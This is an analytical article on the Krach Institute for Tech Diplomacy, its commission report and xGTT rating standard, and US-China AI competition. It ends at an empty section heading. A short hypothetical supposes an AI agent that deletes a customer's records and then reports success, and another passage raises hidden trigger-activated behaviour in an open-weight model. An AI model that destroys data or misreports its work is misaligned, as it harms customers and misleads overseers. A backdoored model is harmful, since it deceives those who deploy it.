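# The Krach Institute on artificial intelligence and US-China competition

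## The institute, its leaders and its statements on AI

The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue is a US nonprofit that works on technology and foreign policy. It belongs to Purdue University, a public research university in Indiana, and has an office in Washington. It uses the term "tech diplomacy" for combining engineering knowledge, business strategy and diplomacy to spread "trusted technology", which roughly means technology that rests on democratic principles and does not expose its adopters to coercion. On its website, the institute describes the threat as "the weaponization of technology by authoritarian regimes", which in practice means primarily China.

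AI is one of many fields the institute covers, along with semiconductors, quantum computing and hypersonic missiles. When its leaders discuss AI, they mostly argue about who makes it, who buys it and which governments gain. Three terms come up throughout. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of goods, software or technology abroad or require a licence for it. In this debate they apply chiefly to AI chips, chipmaking machines and AI models. The AI stack is the set of layers AI depends on, from minerals, energy and chips through data centres to models and applications. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

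### Origins and leadership

The Purdue Research Foundation, a nonprofit affiliate of the university, launched the institute on 7 July 2021 as the Center for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue. The launch announcement, the Krach Institute's *Purdue Launches Nation's First Tech Tank Focused on Intersection of Technology* (2021), described it as a think tank on technology and US foreign policy. Inside INdiana Business' *Daniels*, a news report on the launch, lists AI among the center's main subjects, along with 5G, digital currency and cybersecurity.

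Mung Chiang, then Purdue's dean of engineering, was the founding director. Bonnie Glick, a former deputy head of the US Agency for International Development and a former IBM executive, followed in September 2021. The notice of her appointment, *Center for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue Welcomes Bonnie Glick* (Glick, 2021), still uses the old name. The Krach Institute (2022) later gave September 2021 as its founding date, so accounts of its history give two different months. The Krach Institute (2021) announced its Washington office in October 2021, and Purdue University (2022) was using the present name by April 2022.

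The institute is named after Keith Krach, who founded the business software company Ariba and ran DocuSign, the electronic signature company. He once chaired Purdue's board of trustees, according to Purdue University's *Purdue alumnus Keith Krach receives nation's highest manufacturing honor*. From 2019 to 2021 he was Under Secretary of State for economic affairs and led the Clean Network, a diplomatic campaign to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of 5G networks. The institute treats that campaign as its model.

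Krach is the institute's chairman, and Michelle Giuda is its chief executive. Giuda replaced Glick on 1 November 2022, at first with the title of director. She had previously been Assistant Secretary of State for Global Public Affairs and then an executive at the communications firm Weber Shandwick. The institute's 2026 *About Us* page lists Krach as chairman and Giuda as CEO, and the institute also quoted Giuda as CEO when it recently announced a new senior adviser, the retired ambassador Julie Chung. Chiang, whom the page lists as Purdue's president, and two Purdue trustees hold three of the seven seats on the board of directors. The other members are Krach, a former DocuSign executive, a former ambassador and a venture capitalist.

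The institute's legal form has been described in three ways. *Training Programs* (2022), a set of slides by institute staff for Purdue faculty, describes it as an initiative under the Purdue Research Foundation, and the foundation as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. An institute release on Business Wire gives that status to the institute itself. The About Us page calls it "a non-profit initiative of Purdue University". The institute is most likely a programme of the foundation, and its email addresses still use the foundation's internet domain.

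The institute also calls itself bipartisan, or nonpartisan in the Business Wire release. The membership of its commission gives that claim some support, but it is truer of the honorary posts than of the working ones. Krach, Giuda and Glick all held senior positions in the first Trump administration.

### Training, summits and caucuses

Much of the institute's early work was teaching. In January 2022 it ran a three-hour workshop on hypersonic technology for 21 people in Washington, taught by a Purdue professor. By October it had contracted nine Purdue faculty members as senior research fellows, paid to design and teach short courses for congressional staff, federal departments and allied embassies. According to the slides, the courses were needed because of a growing gap in knowledge between innovators and the public servants who make policy.

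In April 2024 the institute moved this work online as the Tech Diplomacy Academy. According to the institute's *Tech Diplomacy Academy* page, the courses prepare US and allied leaders in government, industry and civil society to use trusted technology. Its users include the US Departments of State and Commerce and DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. The institute puts the academy's reach in the millions, but this figure is based on the audiences of partners such as the Project Management Institute, which has 740,000 members, and LinkedIn Learning, which has 27 million learners. The number of people who have finished a course must be far smaller.

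The institute also holds an annual Trusted Tech Summit. The fourth, on 17 November 2025, drew people from 30 countries, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and officials from the US Commerce Department and Japan's economy ministry. At the summit, the institute launched the Global Trusted Tech Network, an umbrella for its partners and programmes. The network includes Trusted Tech Caucuses, cross-party groups of legislators in the national parliaments of Israel, Romania and Kenya. The Krach Institute's *The Global Trusted Tech Network* page also lists a memorandum with Ukraine. A Ukrainian member of parliament, acting as co-chair of a caucus there, has since endorsed the institute's rating standard.

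The xGTT Standard is a voluntary scheme for rating companies from 0 to 100. It grew out of the institute's largest project, a commission on technology and security.

### The Global Tech Security Commission

The institute launched the Global Tech Security Commission with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Krach chairs it with Kersti Kaljulaid, president of Estonia from 2016 to 2021. Its members worked from 2022 to 2024 and published their results in December 2024 as the Krach Institute's *The Global Tech Security Commission Report*.

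The institute set up the commission itself, so the commission's report has no legal force and does not bind Congress or any government whose former ministers took part. In its own publications, the institute says it chartered the commission "with bipartisan support" from the US Congress, which may sound as if Congress created it by law. That support shows mainly in the list of honorary co-chairs, which includes fifteen current or recent members of Congress. Eight are Republicans, including Tom Cotton and Todd Young, and seven are Democrats, including Mark Warner and Ro Khanna. The other five co-chairs are former officials, including H.R. McMaster and Matthew Pottinger, who both served on the National Security Council.

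The institute says the commission had 38 commissioners and more than 200 experts in all. The report's appendix lists 39 names: eleven for technology sectors, twenty for strategic issues and eight for countries. Each commissioner recruited an advisory council of five to ten people, and these councils account for most of the 200 experts.

Four of the commissioners matter most for AI:

- David Spirk held the brief for artificial intelligence and machine learning. He was a senior counselor at Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies, and had been chief data officer of the US Defense Department.
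- Marcus Jadotte, for cloud computing, was vice president for government affairs and public policy at Google Cloud, and a former Assistant Secretary of Commerce.
- Nazak Nikakhtar, for export controls, had also been an Assistant Secretary of Commerce. When the institute made her a fellow in October 2021, it gave her affiliation as the law firm Wiley Rein.
- Michael Kratsios, for logistics, had been US Chief Technology Officer and a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term. The report gives only these past posts.

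Kratsios returned to government in 2025 as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Two honorary co-chairs, Mike Waltz and Alex Wong, served for some months that year as national security adviser and deputy adviser. People close to the commission therefore reached positions with influence over AI policy, but this does not show that they carried its recommendations with them. All three had long records on technology or China before they joined, and Kratsios's subject on the commission was logistics.

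For the two subjects closest to AI, the institute chose Spirk and Jadotte, whose employers sell AI and computing to governments. They knew the market well, but they also had a commercial interest in the report's central advice that democracies should buy from trusted suppliers.

### Partners and money

The same question arises with the institute's corporate partners. The Krach Institute (2025) named fifteen in its release on the 2025 summit. Six of them cover a good part of the AI stack. Anthropic and Google develop leading AI models, AWS and Google rent out the computing power to run them, and Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek design chips. The other nine are Boeing, Ericsson, Zscaler, Coupang, Strider, Goldilock, TalentCraft and the consultancies Deloitte and Guidehouse.

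The release describes the partners as supporters of the institute's mission, without stating whether they pay or how much. On its network page, the institute says their role includes helping to "inform policy and standards". Some partners have several ties to the institute. Strider, a partner that sells intelligence on foreign threats to companies' technology, had two executives on the commission and received one of the institute's four leadership awards at the 2025 summit. Google, also a partner, had Jadotte on the commission and has the head of its Jigsaw unit on the board that governs the xGTT Standard.

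None of this shows that a company influenced anything the institute has said about AI, and partnership does not commit Anthropic or Google to the institute's views. But the institute intends to rate technology companies for trustworthiness, and its independence would be easier to judge if it published what each partner contributes.

The only large financial figure on record comes from Glick, who said on leaving in October 2022 that "we went from zero to sixty million dollars in that time". She did not explain whether she meant gifts already received, pledges over several years or something else, so the figure is a poor guide to the annual budget. If the institute is a programme of the Purdue Research Foundation, its income is presumably included in the foundation's accounts, where an outsider would struggle to separate it.

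### Which statements on AI count for most

Of the many statements made in the institute's name or by people close to it, the commission report carries the most weight, because the institute published it under its own name after two years of work and listed everyone involved. A person named in the appendix served on the project but does not necessarily agree with everything the report says about AI.

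The institute's web pages and its rating standard carry less weight than the report. They are official but unsigned, and staff revise them over time. The numbers do not always match. The network page lists 17 governors for the xGTT Standard and 18 honorary co-chairs for the commission, while the Krach Institute's *The Global Trusted Tech Standard* page lists 19 governors and the commission report lists 20 co-chairs. Op-eds by Krach or Giuda carry the authority of their posts, but each author is responsible for the argument. Interviews deserve the least weight, because the speaker is answering someone else's questions and an editor writes the headline.

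The difficulty is that the weightiest document is also among the oldest. When the commissioners finished in December 2024, their example of generative AI breaking old boundaries was "ChatGPT 4.0". For the institute's reaction to almost anything since then, one has to go to web pages and television. The main items, in order:

- 2023: the institute holds "Beyond chatbots", an event on AI.
- 23 August 2024: Giuda publishes "Winning the Tech Race" in *The National Interest*, an op-ed calling on American chief executives to lead. The commission later cites it.
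- December 2024: the commission report appears. On 5 December the Krach Institute (2024) announces its plan for the xGTT Standard.
- Early 2025: Giuda discusses DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, on Bloomberg television, and the institute posts two short "Tech Takes" on the company.
- 17 November 2025: the institute launches the Global Trusted Tech Network at its summit.
- 4 August 2026: Krach gives Fox Business an interview on the AI race with China.
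- 13 November 2026: the Krach Institute (2026) launches the xGTT Standard, which covers AI as one of fifteen sectors.

The August interview appears to be the latest statement devoted to AI. Compton (2026) reported in *China narrows America's AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint* that Krach said the United States still leads but Huawei's growth abroad is helping Beijing close the gap. Although the headline identifies him only as a former US official, the institute then published a summary on its own site, *Winning the AI Race Requires a Trusted Full-Stack Ecosystem*, so it clearly endorses the gist. In that summary, the contest involves not only the quality of the leading models but also energy, chips, cloud infrastructure, data centres, talent, financing and the confidence of allied countries and companies, which stretches the AI stack well beyond its usual technical meaning.

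## AI as a contest between free and authoritarian societies

The institute made its fullest case for treating AI as a contest in the commission report of December 2024. It argued that AI is a source of national power, and that authoritarian governments will use it to repress people at home and coerce other countries. Free societies must therefore stay ahead, it argued, and too much regulation in AI's early years could cause them to lose their lead.

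Many politicians in Washington hold similar views. In *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, Quaggin (2026) reported that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana were worried about China eroding the American lead. The institute's argument is unusual mainly because so little of it is about AI. Only about three paragraphs of the commission's analysis deal with AI specifically, and much of the supporting evidence concerns other technologies.

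### Why AI matters, and to whom

The commissioners called AI a "cornerstone of modern technological and economic competition". Their main figure is a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise global GDP by 7% by 2033. Countries that buy AI rather than develop it could receive much of that gain, so the estimate supports the claim that AI is important, but not that a country has to lead in it. The commissioners also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which they dated to 2019, although their own endnote cites a news story from September 2017.

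For the second step, the Krach Institute report gives four examples, none of which is about AI: Russian hypersonic missiles, Chinese research on gene editing for soldiers, Chinese work on breaking encryption with quantum computers, and Iranian and North Korean abuse of cryptocurrency exchanges. Its most direct statement on AI and repression is a quotation from David Spirk, the commissioner for AI, who warned that China's use of AI for "surveillance and social control" could set a precedent for other countries.

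More recent evidence largely supports Spirk. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Steve Feldstein and Shreya Joshi (2026) tracked digital repression, which includes surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. The average score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They attribute much of the rise to AI, because security forces can now search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage far faster than human analysts could, and at a falling price. The scores alone cannot separate AI's effect from other causes.

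But repression also rose in the United States, Argentina and Italy, which fits poorly with a division into free and authoritarian camps. Feldstein and Joshi also argue that the same technologies help people resist. They cite protesters who forced out leaders in Nepal and Bangladesh, and Hungarian voters who removed a powerful incumbent after state corruption was exposed. Those movements relied mostly on smartphones, social media and independent news channels, so they are weak evidence about AI. On present evidence, AI helps governments monitor people more than the reverse, and elected governments are among those using it.

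### Which side Kazakhstan is on

The institute's own guest list complicates the division between free and authoritarian societies. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Burundi and Uganda had representatives at the November 2025 summit, where the institute launched its network for those who see technology as central to the contest between freedom and authoritarianism. Freedom House, a US organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties, rated all four countries "Not Free" in its 2025 survey.

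The Krach Institute's ties with governments go beyond summit attendance, which does not in itself make a government a member of the network. The institute lists Burundi and Uganda among the governments with early programmes at its Tech Diplomacy Academy. Its newsletter *Dueling Visions for AI* (2025) describes a roundtable on "trusted AI" that the institute held in summer 2025, with Google's support, for diplomats from Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Kyrgyzstan.

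The commission had justified such contacts by arguing that, without a concerted effort, developing countries could fall permanently into the orbit of authoritarian powers. This makes strategic sense, because a boycott of every unfree government would leave much of Central Asia and Africa to Chinese suppliers. But the commission defined authoritarian regimes by how they govern, with power concentrated in a party, regime or dictator, while in practice the institute seems to divide countries by whether they are rivals of the United States or might still be won over. Spirk's warning therefore also applies to the institute's guests, since a government could buy AI from a trusted supplier and use it against its own opponents.

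*The New Cold War With China*, a September 2023 post on Harry Targ's personal blog, gives a harsher account of the same division. Targ, a retired Purdue political scientist, names the institute as an example of universities mobilising for a new Cold War. In his view, the United States is a declining power trying to recover its dominance, and its politicians find a foreign enemy useful at home. He would prefer peaceful coexistence with China. The post helps explain why some people at Purdue might object to the institute, but it deals mostly with motives. It does not discuss AI or whether Chinese technology exposes its buyers to coercion, a question that would matter even if Targ were right about American motives.

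### Who is ahead

The commission compared the two sides with a SWOT analysis, a method from business planning that lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.

| | Free societies | Authoritarian regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Shared values, alliances, innovative companies, capital | Power to mobilise all of society, speed, subsidies, readiness to break rules |
| Weaknesses | Slow lawmaking, poor coordination, conflicting national interests | Political instability, limits on innovation, few real allies, state-run economies |
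| Opportunities | Control of access to large markets, power to fund innovation and block hostile technology | Products already in use across free societies, subsidised industries that could dominate world markets |
| Threats | Huawei and similar suppliers already inside their systems, theft and influence operations | Popular discontent, retaliation from abroad |

The right-hand column groups China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together, although only China competes with the United States in advanced AI. The commissioners' example of a leading AI innovator in the free world is Palantir, where Spirk was a senior counselor. That is also an odd choice for December 2024, when other companies were building the frontier models.

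Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) made a more informative comparison in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group. They compared China with a group of allied economies they call the G7+ at each layer of the AI stack. They judged the G7+ dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and slightly ahead in connectivity. They judged China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They found the two sides level in AI models. The findings on minerals and energy support the commission's warnings about dependence on Chinese materials and AI's need for electricity. The finding on models fits poorly with the commission's claim that a lack of freedom limits innovation.

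DeepSeek cast doubt on that claim within two months of the report. On 27 January 2025, as investors reacted to the Chinese company's new model, R1, the chip designer Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a one-day record according to the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* (2025). R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks at a price 90% lower. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes DeepSeek as a flat organisation staffed by recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, who largely chose their own tasks. This resembles the working culture that the commission associated with free societies.

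Giuda responded on Bloomberg television the next day. According to the institute's summary, *Michelle Giuda Discusses the DeepSeek AI News on Bloomberg’s Balance of Power* (2025), she doubted DeepSeek's figures about itself, saying it would be "highly contrary to the Chinese playbook" for all of them to be true. Even if they were true, she said, America should launch its "next 10 Stargates". Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and others to build data centres in the United States. Her caution about the figures was reasonable. But she proposed more computing power, in which the United States already led, when DeepSeek had surprised people by apparently doing so much with less.

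Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, followed DeepSeek in July 2026 with Kimi K3. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country. Free societies can hardly count on China's political system to keep it behind, though China might innovate even more if it were free.

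The institute looks to companies to lead the competition with China. In *Winning the Tech Race*, Giuda (2024) urged chief executives to give up a "compliance mindset", and the commission quoted her view that the impetus for winning would come from business leaders more than from government. Private investment drives American AI, while state planning plays a larger part in China, as Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also notes. But the commissioners complained that American investors had put as much as $3 trillion into Chinese companies between 2013 and 2023, and that business groups press governments to protect profitable ties with China. Giuda's argument works when profit and the national interest align, but when they conflict, someone other than the chief executive, usually a government, has to decide.

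### What would count as winning

Giuda wrote in 2024 that the United States and its allies "have no choice but to win". The commission's seventh principle is "Play to Win", and its stated goal is the "global triumph of trusted technologies". Neither text gives a test for whether the contest has been won, but the commission asks for action on its five priorities within one to five years, which means by the end of 2029 at the latest.

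Others have defined winning more specifically. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says that winning would mean 80% of the world using the American tech stack and losing would mean 80% using China's, according to The Daily Wire's *China Makes Major Move to Challenge U.S. for Key Tech Dominance*. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) describes the White House as already focusing on market share that year. After the release of ChatGPT, the belief also became popular in Washington that whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, would gain lasting dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this belief.

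Which country is ahead in AI depends on the goal. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. But Chinese developers are also pursuing other kinds of progress, and Brookings says China leads in physical AI, which includes robots.

The institute's position is closest to Sacks's, because it cares most about which technology other countries adopt. Krach's list in August 2026 ranged from energy to the confidence of allies. A contest over market share has no natural end, however, because customers can switch. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that Washington needs "a clear definition of success". The institute needs one too, because without it nobody can say when the urgency that justifies light regulation is over.

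### Racing and safety

A race can make accidents more likely. A developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut testing short, and a government that fears losing has a reason to allow it. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, it might matter little whether its makers lived in a democracy. Sullivan told a Harvard forum in October 2026 that the United States was about six months ahead, and he cautioned against staying ahead at the expense of safety (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

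The commission did not answer the objection that the race itself might make AI less safe. It called ethics and risk mitigation "essential", and its doctrine includes a principle of human control, but it treated safety as something to balance against speed. The institute's summaries of Giuda's DeepSeek interview and Krach's August 2026 interview do not mention the problem either.

Falling behind would be dangerous too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, warned that a "techno-authoritarian future" was far more likely without substantial changes. Countries that depended on Chinese AI might find it hard to resist Chinese pressure, and American caution would not make Chinese developers careful. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology adviser, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that he expected transformative AI within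 about three years, and argued that the United States should not let this become a close race.

A large lead could make AI safer, because the leader could stop to test a model without being overtaken. This is probably the best defence of the institute's position, but it works only if the leader is willing to give up some of the lead to be cautious. The commission asked for the lead but did not discuss using it this way. A six-month lead leaves little time for testing, and there may be no time at all if the Rhodium researchers are right about models.

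### Talking to Beijing

Some of these risks could be negotiated, but the institute expects little from negotiation. Its *News & Resources* page gives one of Giuda's Bloomberg interviews the headline "US-China Negotiations Won't Bring Stability—American Leadership Will". The headline is undated, but its place in the list suggests that the interview came before the November 2025 summit. According to the institute's *Michelle Giuda Discusses US-China Trade Talks on Bloomberg* (2025), she said in July 2025 that it was still unclear how important China was as an export market for American technology. The institute took this as a reason to move fast with allies.

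That summer Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a global body to govern AI. The Krach Institute newsletter predicted that the system, "presumably controlled by Beijing", would build the Communist Party's values into AI and put democracy and Taiwan's status off limits. Chinese censorship makes the fear understandable, but the newsletter cited no rule that would give Beijing control of the proposed body.

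The US and Chinese governments have since shown interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to further talks after a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Wire China. The topics reportedly planned for the summit were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

An agreement to keep talking is a modest result, and the institute's doubts, which others share, remain reasonable. In PBS's *Analysts break down Trump-Xi meeting and calls for stability and cooperation*, one analyst warned that China wanted guardrails that would give it a veto over American security decisions. The Atlantic Council's *The myth of US-China stability* argues that the two presidents mean very different futures by "stability".

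Giuda's headline goes further by presenting leadership and negotiation as alternatives. Two governments can compete for customers and still warn each other about an AI system that behaves dangerously. After meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, Steven Kelly argued in *Ahead of Beijing*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that common cause on risks neither country can manage alone "is not a concession". Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment conceded that there will never be a good time for AI diplomacy with China, but thought 2026 was a much better time than 2024. A channel for warnings about dangerous AI systems would do little to reduce the US lead, and the Krach Institute has not explained why it would be a mistake.

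### The dispute over AI rules at home

The commission's last step concerns the "danger of over-regulation in the early stages of AI development". It asked for a balanced approach that leaves room for experiments, but it did not name an AI law that had gone too far or describe duties it would accept. Its closest evidence was its observation that no company worth more than €100 billion had been set up in Europe in fifty years. That record covers the whole economy and has many possible causes.

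In the US debate, this puts the institute nearer to those who fear regulation than to those who want binding safety duties. In *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry*, Thibaut (2025) described technology executives warning that regulation and antitrust measures would stop American AI companies from out-innovating China. Thibaut objected that a policy focused only on Chinese security risks overlooks flaws in the American technology industry. The commission's conclusion opens with a quotation from the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The manifesto lists "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for a campaign against technology, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's view that risk mitigation is essential.

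Some rules would reduce an American lead more than others. A law that delayed every American release by a month would use up a sixth of a six-month lead. A duty to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, like the one California imposed on large AI developers in 2025, would cause much less delay. Anthropic, one of the institute's partners, endorsed the California law. The commission's warning covers both kinds of rule without distinguishing them. The institute has put its own effort into a voluntary rating.

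## What trusted technology means and how it is scored

The rating, called the xGTT Standard, is based on the Krach Institute's definition of trusted technology. Under that definition, the technology's design, development and supply chain are "rooted in democratic principles that advance freedom and innovation", and its adoption leads to "accountable, contestable, and governable interdependence among trusted partners" rather than coercive or unaccountable dependency.

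The words about democratic principles concern the technology's origin, meaning who made it, with which components and under what laws. The words about interdependence mean that the buyer should be able to hold the supplier to account, challenge its decisions and set rules for it.

Technology can meet one half of the definition and fail the other. A ministry that runs all its services on one American cloud, with no practical way to leave, has bought from a democracy but is still dependent on its supplier. A university that downloads a Chinese AI model and runs it on its own machines avoids that dependence, but the model doesn't come from a democracy. Strictly, neither arrangement qualifies, because the definition requires both halves. The institute's warnings, however, are mostly about Chinese suppliers.

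The definition is also partly circular, because it explains trusted technology in terms of trusted partners. According to the institute's site, the standard includes 21 "democratic jurisdictions", and assessors presumably use those jurisdictions' laws and official lists.

### The ten principles and AI

The Trusted Tech Doctrine, which the commission wrote in 2024, spells out the values behind the definition. To count as trusted, technology must:

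1. advance freedom
2. protect human rights
3. respect privacy
4. be subject to the rule of law
5. safeguard intellectual property
6. be subject to human direction and control
7. be transparent
8. follow scientific values, such as openness and replicability
9. respect the environment
10. respect national sovereignty

The principle of human control comes closest to the worries of AI safety researchers. The commissioners' only explanation of it is that without oversight, technology "could be unpredictable, harmful, or misaligned with ethics and the law", which gives a reason for oversight but doesn't specify how much is enough. A company that has a person approve every action of an AI agent and one that has someone read a log once a month could both claim to comply.

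The Krach Institute's 2024 report demanded more transparency than the institute's 2026 website does. The commissioners wanted users to understand how algorithms reach decisions and outsiders to be able to "identify biases, errors, or harmful practices". The website keeps the first aim but drops the second. Both call for public information, "including governance policies", which a developer could supply without letting outsiders test its model.

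The privacy principle covers personal, corporate and government data, and it requires "timely notice and consent". Developers train large models on text from the web, usually without asking the people who wrote it or are described in it. Most leading models, including American ones, would fail a strict reading of this requirement.

Under the sovereignty principle, citizens, companies and governments should keep ownership of their sensitive information and control over their "national destiny". The principle favours AI that a country can run for itself. A closed American model, which customers reach through its maker's servers, meets this standard less well than an open-weight model on local hardware, even if the open-weight model is Chinese.

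### From a label to a score

The standard changed considerably between its announcement and its launch. In December 2024 the Krach Institute planned to label "countries, companies and organizations" as providers of trusted technology, after judging them on three pillars: development, deployment and governance. Its example criteria included intellectual property law, ethical sourcing, labour and environmental standards, and data privacy. A new Trusted Tech Certification Center was to decide who deserved the label.

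In 2025, when Krach spoke at the chip industry conference SEMICON West, the Krach Institute described the standard as a benchmark for technologies. In mid-2026, an earlier version of the institute's website, *The Global Trusted Tech (xGTT) Standard*, still listed the three pillars and called the scheme "voluntary, market-driven". By September 2026 the institute was offering to rate companies on four pillars and give them a numerical score, and it formally launched the standard that November.

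The institute rates companies, so it does not score individual AI models or have to grade the governments it invites to its events, such as those of Kazakhstan and Uganda.

The institute's own staff carry out the evaluations, typically in four to six weeks. They start with eight red lines, any one of which disqualifies a company at once. The evidence for these comes from four kinds of official record:

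- sanctions lists
- export-control registers, which name companies that exporters may not freely supply
- enforcement actions against forced labour
- governments' public findings about who was behind a cyberattack

The assessors may then attach jurisdiction flags for risks that allied democracies regulate differently. A face-recognition company that operates legally in the United States but breaks European privacy law might get one. A flag adds a disclosure to the company's score card but never lowers the score. This could matter a great deal for AI because the European Union has a binding AI law, while the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. If the institute handles those differences through flags, a company could ignore one ally's stricter rules without lowering its score.

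Finally, the assessors apply seventeen criteria, grouped in four weighted pillars, to reach a score from 0 to 100. The institute has given the weights but not the formula. The following example is invented and assumes a simple weighted average.

| Pillar | Weight | Invented pillar score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology governance | 35% | 80 | 28.0 |
| Legal and regulatory | 25% | 70 | 17.5 |
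| Transparency | 25% | 40 | 10.0 |
| Security and responsibility | 15% | 90 | 13.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 69.0 |

If the assessors then found the company on a relevant sanctions list, the 69 would no longer count for anything.

The weights also show what the institute considers important. On the same assumption, a company with full marks elsewhere and zero for security and responsibility would still get 85. It is hard to say whether 85 or 69 is a good result, because the institute sorts scores into "classification bands" but does not give the cut-offs on its site.

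### Trusted, trustworthy and safe

The institute uses "trusted" and "trustworthy" almost interchangeably. In most writing on AI, a trustworthy or safe system gives reliable answers, resists misuse and does what its operators intend. For the institute, whether a technology is trusted depends mainly on who made it and under what law, so a model's safety doesn't determine whether it counts as trusted.

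The IEEE Standards Association, part of the engineers' professional body IEEE, and three European partners published a specification (2024) that is closer to the usual meaning. Assessors use it to grade an AI system, not its maker, on six principles. The specification and the institute's doctrine both cover human oversight, privacy, transparency and the environment. The doctrine leaves out technical robustness and safety, a separate principle in the specification, but includes national sovereignty and intellectual property, which the specification does not.

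The most widely used certificate falls between the two. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. The company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold the certificate, according to Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. Bologa points out that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude, so it does not show that a model is safe either.

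Its main advantage over the xGTT Standard is the separation of roles. Standards organisations write the rules, private certification bodies do the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the auditors. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four certifiers for this standard worldwide. The xGTT Standard has no comparable outside check, because the Krach Institute both runs the scheme and does the ratings.

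Neither an ISO certificate nor an xGTT score has automatic legal effect. A European standard published in July 2026 should soon have such an effect. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the EU's AI law it covers.

### A Chinese model on an American server

Suppose an American software company downloads Kimi K3, the open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, and builds a product on it, using servers in Virginia. Moonshot cannot read the customers' questions or switch the model off. The American company therefore depends less on its supplier than it would if it rented a closed model from any company, American or Chinese.

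The model still fails the institute's definition because of its origin. One argument for this is that moving a model to Virginia does not remove what its developer put in during training, which could include censored answers or, in principle, hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. The company can test for both, but tests for hidden triggers are unreliable.

The institute could also argue that even if one downloaded copy does little harm, developers worldwide who build their software on Chinese models will depend on Chinese companies for new versions. That dependence would be real, but weaker than dependence on a 5G supplier, which maintains and updates a network for years. A company that dislikes the next version of Kimi can keep the old one or switch to another model.

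The xGTT Standard does not settle the matter, because it scores companies. The institute could rate Moonshot and the American company separately. Since the definition mentions supply chains, building on a Chinese model should presumably count against the American company, but the published pillars and weights do not show whether it does, or by how much. A company choosing an AI model would probably want the institute to answer this question most.

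### A high score and a bad model

Suppose an American developer scores 95, and its AI agent deletes a customer's records and then reports that the job went well. This would not normally appear in any of the official records behind the red lines. The assessors might take points off under security and responsibility, and also under transparency if the developer had hidden the problem. But on a simple weighted average, the security and responsibility pillar is worth only 15 points.

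The customer would have learned from the score that the developer was probably law-abiding and well run, but little about whether to give the agent access to its database. The institute could fairly reply that no rating of a whole company can settle that question, and that buyers should also test the product. But then it should say clearly that a high score is no evidence that a model is safe. The site lists "AI safety and assurance" among the technologies the standard covers, which could easily give a buyer the opposite impression.

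### Politics in the score

The xGTT rating is partly political, although its scale of 0 to 100 makes it look like a technical measurement. Governments put companies on sanctions and export-control lists for foreign policy reasons as well as for misconduct. As a result, a Chinese company with excellent engineering could fail at the red lines while an American company with careless engineering passed.

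The institute is open about its politics, and the doctrine's first principle is that technology must advance freedom. Politics also matter to security, because if a government can order a company to hand over data or alter a product, testing the current product cannot rule out that risk. The red lines are separate from the score, so a reader can see when an official list was decisive. It is harder to tell how much political judgment goes into the governance and legal pillars, which together make up 60% of the score.

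Some technology companies have tried to define trust without reference to nationality. In February 2026, fifteen companies from ten countries launched the Trusted Tech Alliance (2026) at the Munich Security Conference, with commitments that apply "regardless of a supplier's nationality". Its five principles, as Business Standard (2026) lists them, include transparent corporate governance, supply-chain oversight, data protection and independent assessment. The principles overlap heavily with the institute's. But the alliance's members are the suppliers themselves, and their principles do not address what happens when a member's own government makes conflicting demands.

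The institute's board of governors is its best answer to the charge of American bias. The nineteen members come from nine countries and four continents, and the chair is Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Some members are from India and Nigeria, which are not formal US allies. The board must approve any change to the criteria, weights or bands, which makes it harder for staff to adjust the formula in favour of a particular company. The institute does not mention any role for the board in individual ratings, where favouritism would be easiest.

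### Rating one's own partners

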